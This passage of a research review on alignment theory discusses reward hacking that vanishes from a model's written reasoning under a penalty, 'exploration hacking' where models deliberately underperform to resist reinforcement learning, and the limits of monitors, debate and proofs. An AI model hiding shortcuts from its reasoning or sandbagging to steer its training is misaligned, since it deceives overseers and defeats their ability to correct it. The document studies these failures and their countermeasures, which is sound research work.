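A flawed grader causes the same problem as a biased annotator. Google described an example in its October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features that usually accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, the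 number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run at Google, where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably made them disappear in the other run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

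More data couldn't have solved this. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.5 points on average and a shortcut earns 1, but the grader deducts 2 points whenever the model's written reasoning mentions the shortcut. The shortcut is worth −1 if the model mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. A learner with perfect estimates of all three values would take the shortcut and not mention it. Models may also be getting better at leaving things out of their written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study from OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over that reasoning.

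### When the model decides what to try

In the theory of exploration, a policy fails to try an answer simply because the answer has a low probability. A capable model might also avoid an answer on purpose. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) uses its title term for cases where a model strategically alters its exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the result. The formal definition requires that the model almost never produces the behaviour developers hope to reinforce, even though it can produce it, for example on a similar prompt or after a small change to its parameters.

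Such a model could prevent training from reinforcing that behaviour, and the reward curve wouldn't always show it. The curve stays flat if the model avoids every high-scoring answer, but it can rise normally if the model earns reward in ways that it prefers and developers don't.

To see whether this is possible, Jang and colleagues trained models to underperform on chosen tasks. Some then resisted reinforcement learning on those tasks while keeping their abilities elsewhere. Countermeasures worked fairly well. Another language model could identify the resistant models from their outputs, small random changes to their parameters partly restored performance, and supervised fine-tuning on good solutions recovered the hidden ability within about 100 steps. The researchers had expected this because the models reasoned openly about underperforming. Jang and colleagues also found that current frontier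 models sometimes reason about suppressing exploration when they know enough about their training. These models mainly lacked a tendency to act on such plans.

The UK government's AI Security Institute lists exploration hacking among its research priorities. Its *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* asks whether an entropy bonus, a KL constraint or pessimistic bootstrapping could prevent exploration hacking without greatly increasing the amount of data needed for training. These tools are the same as, or closely related to, those in the eight cases. None of the work covered here has tested them for this purpose, but what is known about them gives some reasons to doubt they would work.

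An entropy bonus rewards any kind of variety. On a coding benchmark, Jang and colleagues' altered model gave more varied answers than the original, so a model can apparently give varied answers and still avoid particular ones.

The effect of a KL constraint depends on its reference policy and its direction. If the reference policy already avoids the answer, the constraint helps the trained policy keep avoiding it. But if a trusted earlier model gives the answer 20% of the time and the trained policy cuts this to one in a million, the usual divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is only 0.22, and it would hardly change if the answer vanished completely. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, is about 2.3 and grows without limit as the answer gets rarer. Some training programs penalized this reverse divergence by mistake, but it would be better than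 the usual one at keeping the answer from disappearing.

Pessimistic bootstrapping fits several value estimates to resampled data and uses the low end of their range. Because there is almost no data on the avoided answers, this method alone seems more likely to help the model avoid them.

UK AISI's suggestion for measuring the problem seems more promising. Developers could draw many samples from a trusted model to estimate how much reward a model should find through exploration. If a weaker trusted model solves a task several times in 500 attempts and a stronger model fails all 500 of its own, the stronger model would deserve a closer look.

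### Theory about honesty and debate

The third premise is the weakest, because much alignment theory addresses the problems that statistical theory leaves out. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, under rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy. The theorems concern the game's equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy. We can infer little about the usefulness of those theorems from whether a margin of error carried over to neural networks.

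Two of the difficulties recur, however. UK AISI's alignment team notes that learning theory can show that training gets close to an optimum, but only if everything is convex. The pessimistic derivation of DPO's supervised loss failed because of a similar assumption. The other difficulty is rare failures, which the team also raises. A typical guarantee allows a small error rate $\varepsilon$, and standard learning theory treats the errors as random. Suppose a model answers a million questions, 100 of them critical, with an error rate of 0.1%. If its 1,000 errors fall at random, the expected number on critical questions is 0.1. A model that can choose where to fail could get all 100 wrong. None of the eight cases involved an opponent that could do this.

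The team also wants debate protocols that tolerate systematic human error. One idea is to assume judges are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions, and have the protocol report uncertainty if some choice of that fraction could reverse the answer. This worst-case choice is much like the adversary in Liu and colleagues' theory of pessimism, but it changes the labels instead of choosing among rewards that fit them.

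Evidence from practice is limited so far. According to UK AISI, researchers have struggled to show benefits from debate beyond very short exchanges, even with frontier models.

### The case for guarantees

UK AISI's team argues for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will meet a specification given enough resources, such as good human data and training time. The team would combine these proofs with evidence that training converges. It considers experiments on current models too weak to establish safety on their own, and full formal verification too hard to achieve. It says it is far from being able to make a safety case this way, because of exploration hacking and because a dishonest debater can produce arguments that an honest one can't feasibly refute.

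The institute has paid for some of this research through a fund whose backers include governments, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round, in 2025, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Applications are closed. The institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expects to offer other academic grants.

Members of the team have since joined researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies learning theory to alignment, to form the nonprofit Resolution, originally named Sequent. In *Sequent*, Irving, Alex HT and colleagues argue that the AI companies' empirical programmes are unlikely to give confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system. They plan both theoretical and empirical bets, and accept that all of them could fail. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts the initial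 funding at $108 million, with another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

### The case for measurement, and for impossibility results

Other researchers would start by measuring how behaviour changes during training. Apollo Research, which studies scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing aims of its own), announced in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it would now mainly study whether and how scheming will arise as training scales up. It still tests current models, but as a second priority, because such tests can't show what the next generation will do. Apollo and UK AISI therefore agree that testing today's models has this weakness, and disagree mainly about how to make up for it. The record gives Apollo's approach some support, because measurements repeatedly overturned plausible explanations, as with the robots that improved while their gradient estimates were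 mostly noise.

A third group values theory mainly for showing what can't work. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, wants precise definitions of safety, explicit assumptions, impossibility results and new mechanisms with guarantees. It argues that testing can find failures but can't show that a whole class of them is absent. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* also lists impossibility results and indicators of failure among the things theory can provide.

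This view fits the eight cases well. The proof that the KL penalty grows too slowly led to χPO, and Foster and colleagues' lower bound explains why no bonus is enough when a model almost never produces a good answer. But such results depend on their assumptions, and a proof that no method works in the worst case may have little bearing on typical data.

### What to look for in a proposal

The cases suggest three practical tests for new theoretical work. The most useful one is whether researchers can measure the key quantity on a real model. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does well here. It borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which for a single update says

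$$\Delta \bar z \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w},$$

where $z$ marks whether an answer has some trait, $w$ is the factor by which the update multiplies the answer's probability before rescaling, and bars denote averages. If 20% of answers flatter the user and the update multiplies their probability by 1.2 while leaving the others alone, the share rises to about 23%. The reward needn't target flattery for this to happen, because a correlation is enough. In a simulation with GRPO, the equation tracked the trait closely, and a trait that no answer displayed could neither rise nor fall. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, which its authors tested on real models, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

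The work should also include an experiment that separates the effect of its proposed mechanism from generic gains. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) is a good example. Consistency training uses a model's agreement with itself in place of human labels. In the paper's theory, selecting consistent answers affects alignment only if the share of misaligned answers differs between high and low consistency scores. Suppose misaligned answers make up 20% of the lower-scoring half and 40% of the higher-scoring half. Keeping only the higher-scoring half raises the misaligned share from 30% to 40%. If the share is 30% in both halves, selection leaves it unchanged.

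In most experiments the share barely varied with the score, yet alignment still changed. Training without selection did about as well or better, so the mechanism in the theorem wasn't the main cause. The paper attributes the changes to shifts in the training data caused by the labelling process. But in a case where the share did vary with the score, the theory's predictions held. Developers can therefore still use the theory as a check before training, even though it failed as a general explanation.

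Finally, researchers should state what happens when a proposal's assumptions fail. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's output. The stage improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The objective is measurable and needs no labels. But reasoning can predict an answer perfectly and still omit where the answer came from, such as a leaked answer key. A test on models that hide their motives while stating their answers plainly would show how much this matters.

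These tests favour theory that stays close to current models. Impossibility results shouldn't have to pass the first two, since they offer no mechanism to measure. Early work on debate may need time before anyone can measure its key quantities. The third test matters most for both kinds of work.

### If proofs become cheap

In 2026 AI systems proved long-open theorems, often with proofs that a computer could check. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model or that a model's errors are random. This suggests that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the assumptions and testing them on real models should take up more of the remaining work in alignment theory.

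Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects AI agents to design and run many alignment experiments before long, but treats choosing what to measure as a separate task, and often the hardest part of empirical research. Resolution hopes to use theory to decide which automated research is worth pursuing, on the principle that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". A theorem can guide that choice only if its assumptions hold for the system being studied. One that assumes unbiased labels could misdirect many automated experiments if the labels are biased.

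If AI makes proofs easier to produce, it could also make assumptions easier to examine. A theorist could ask an AI system how much of a guarantee still holds if 5% of the labels are wrong, if the errors favour flattering answers, or if the model can choose which 5% to exploit.
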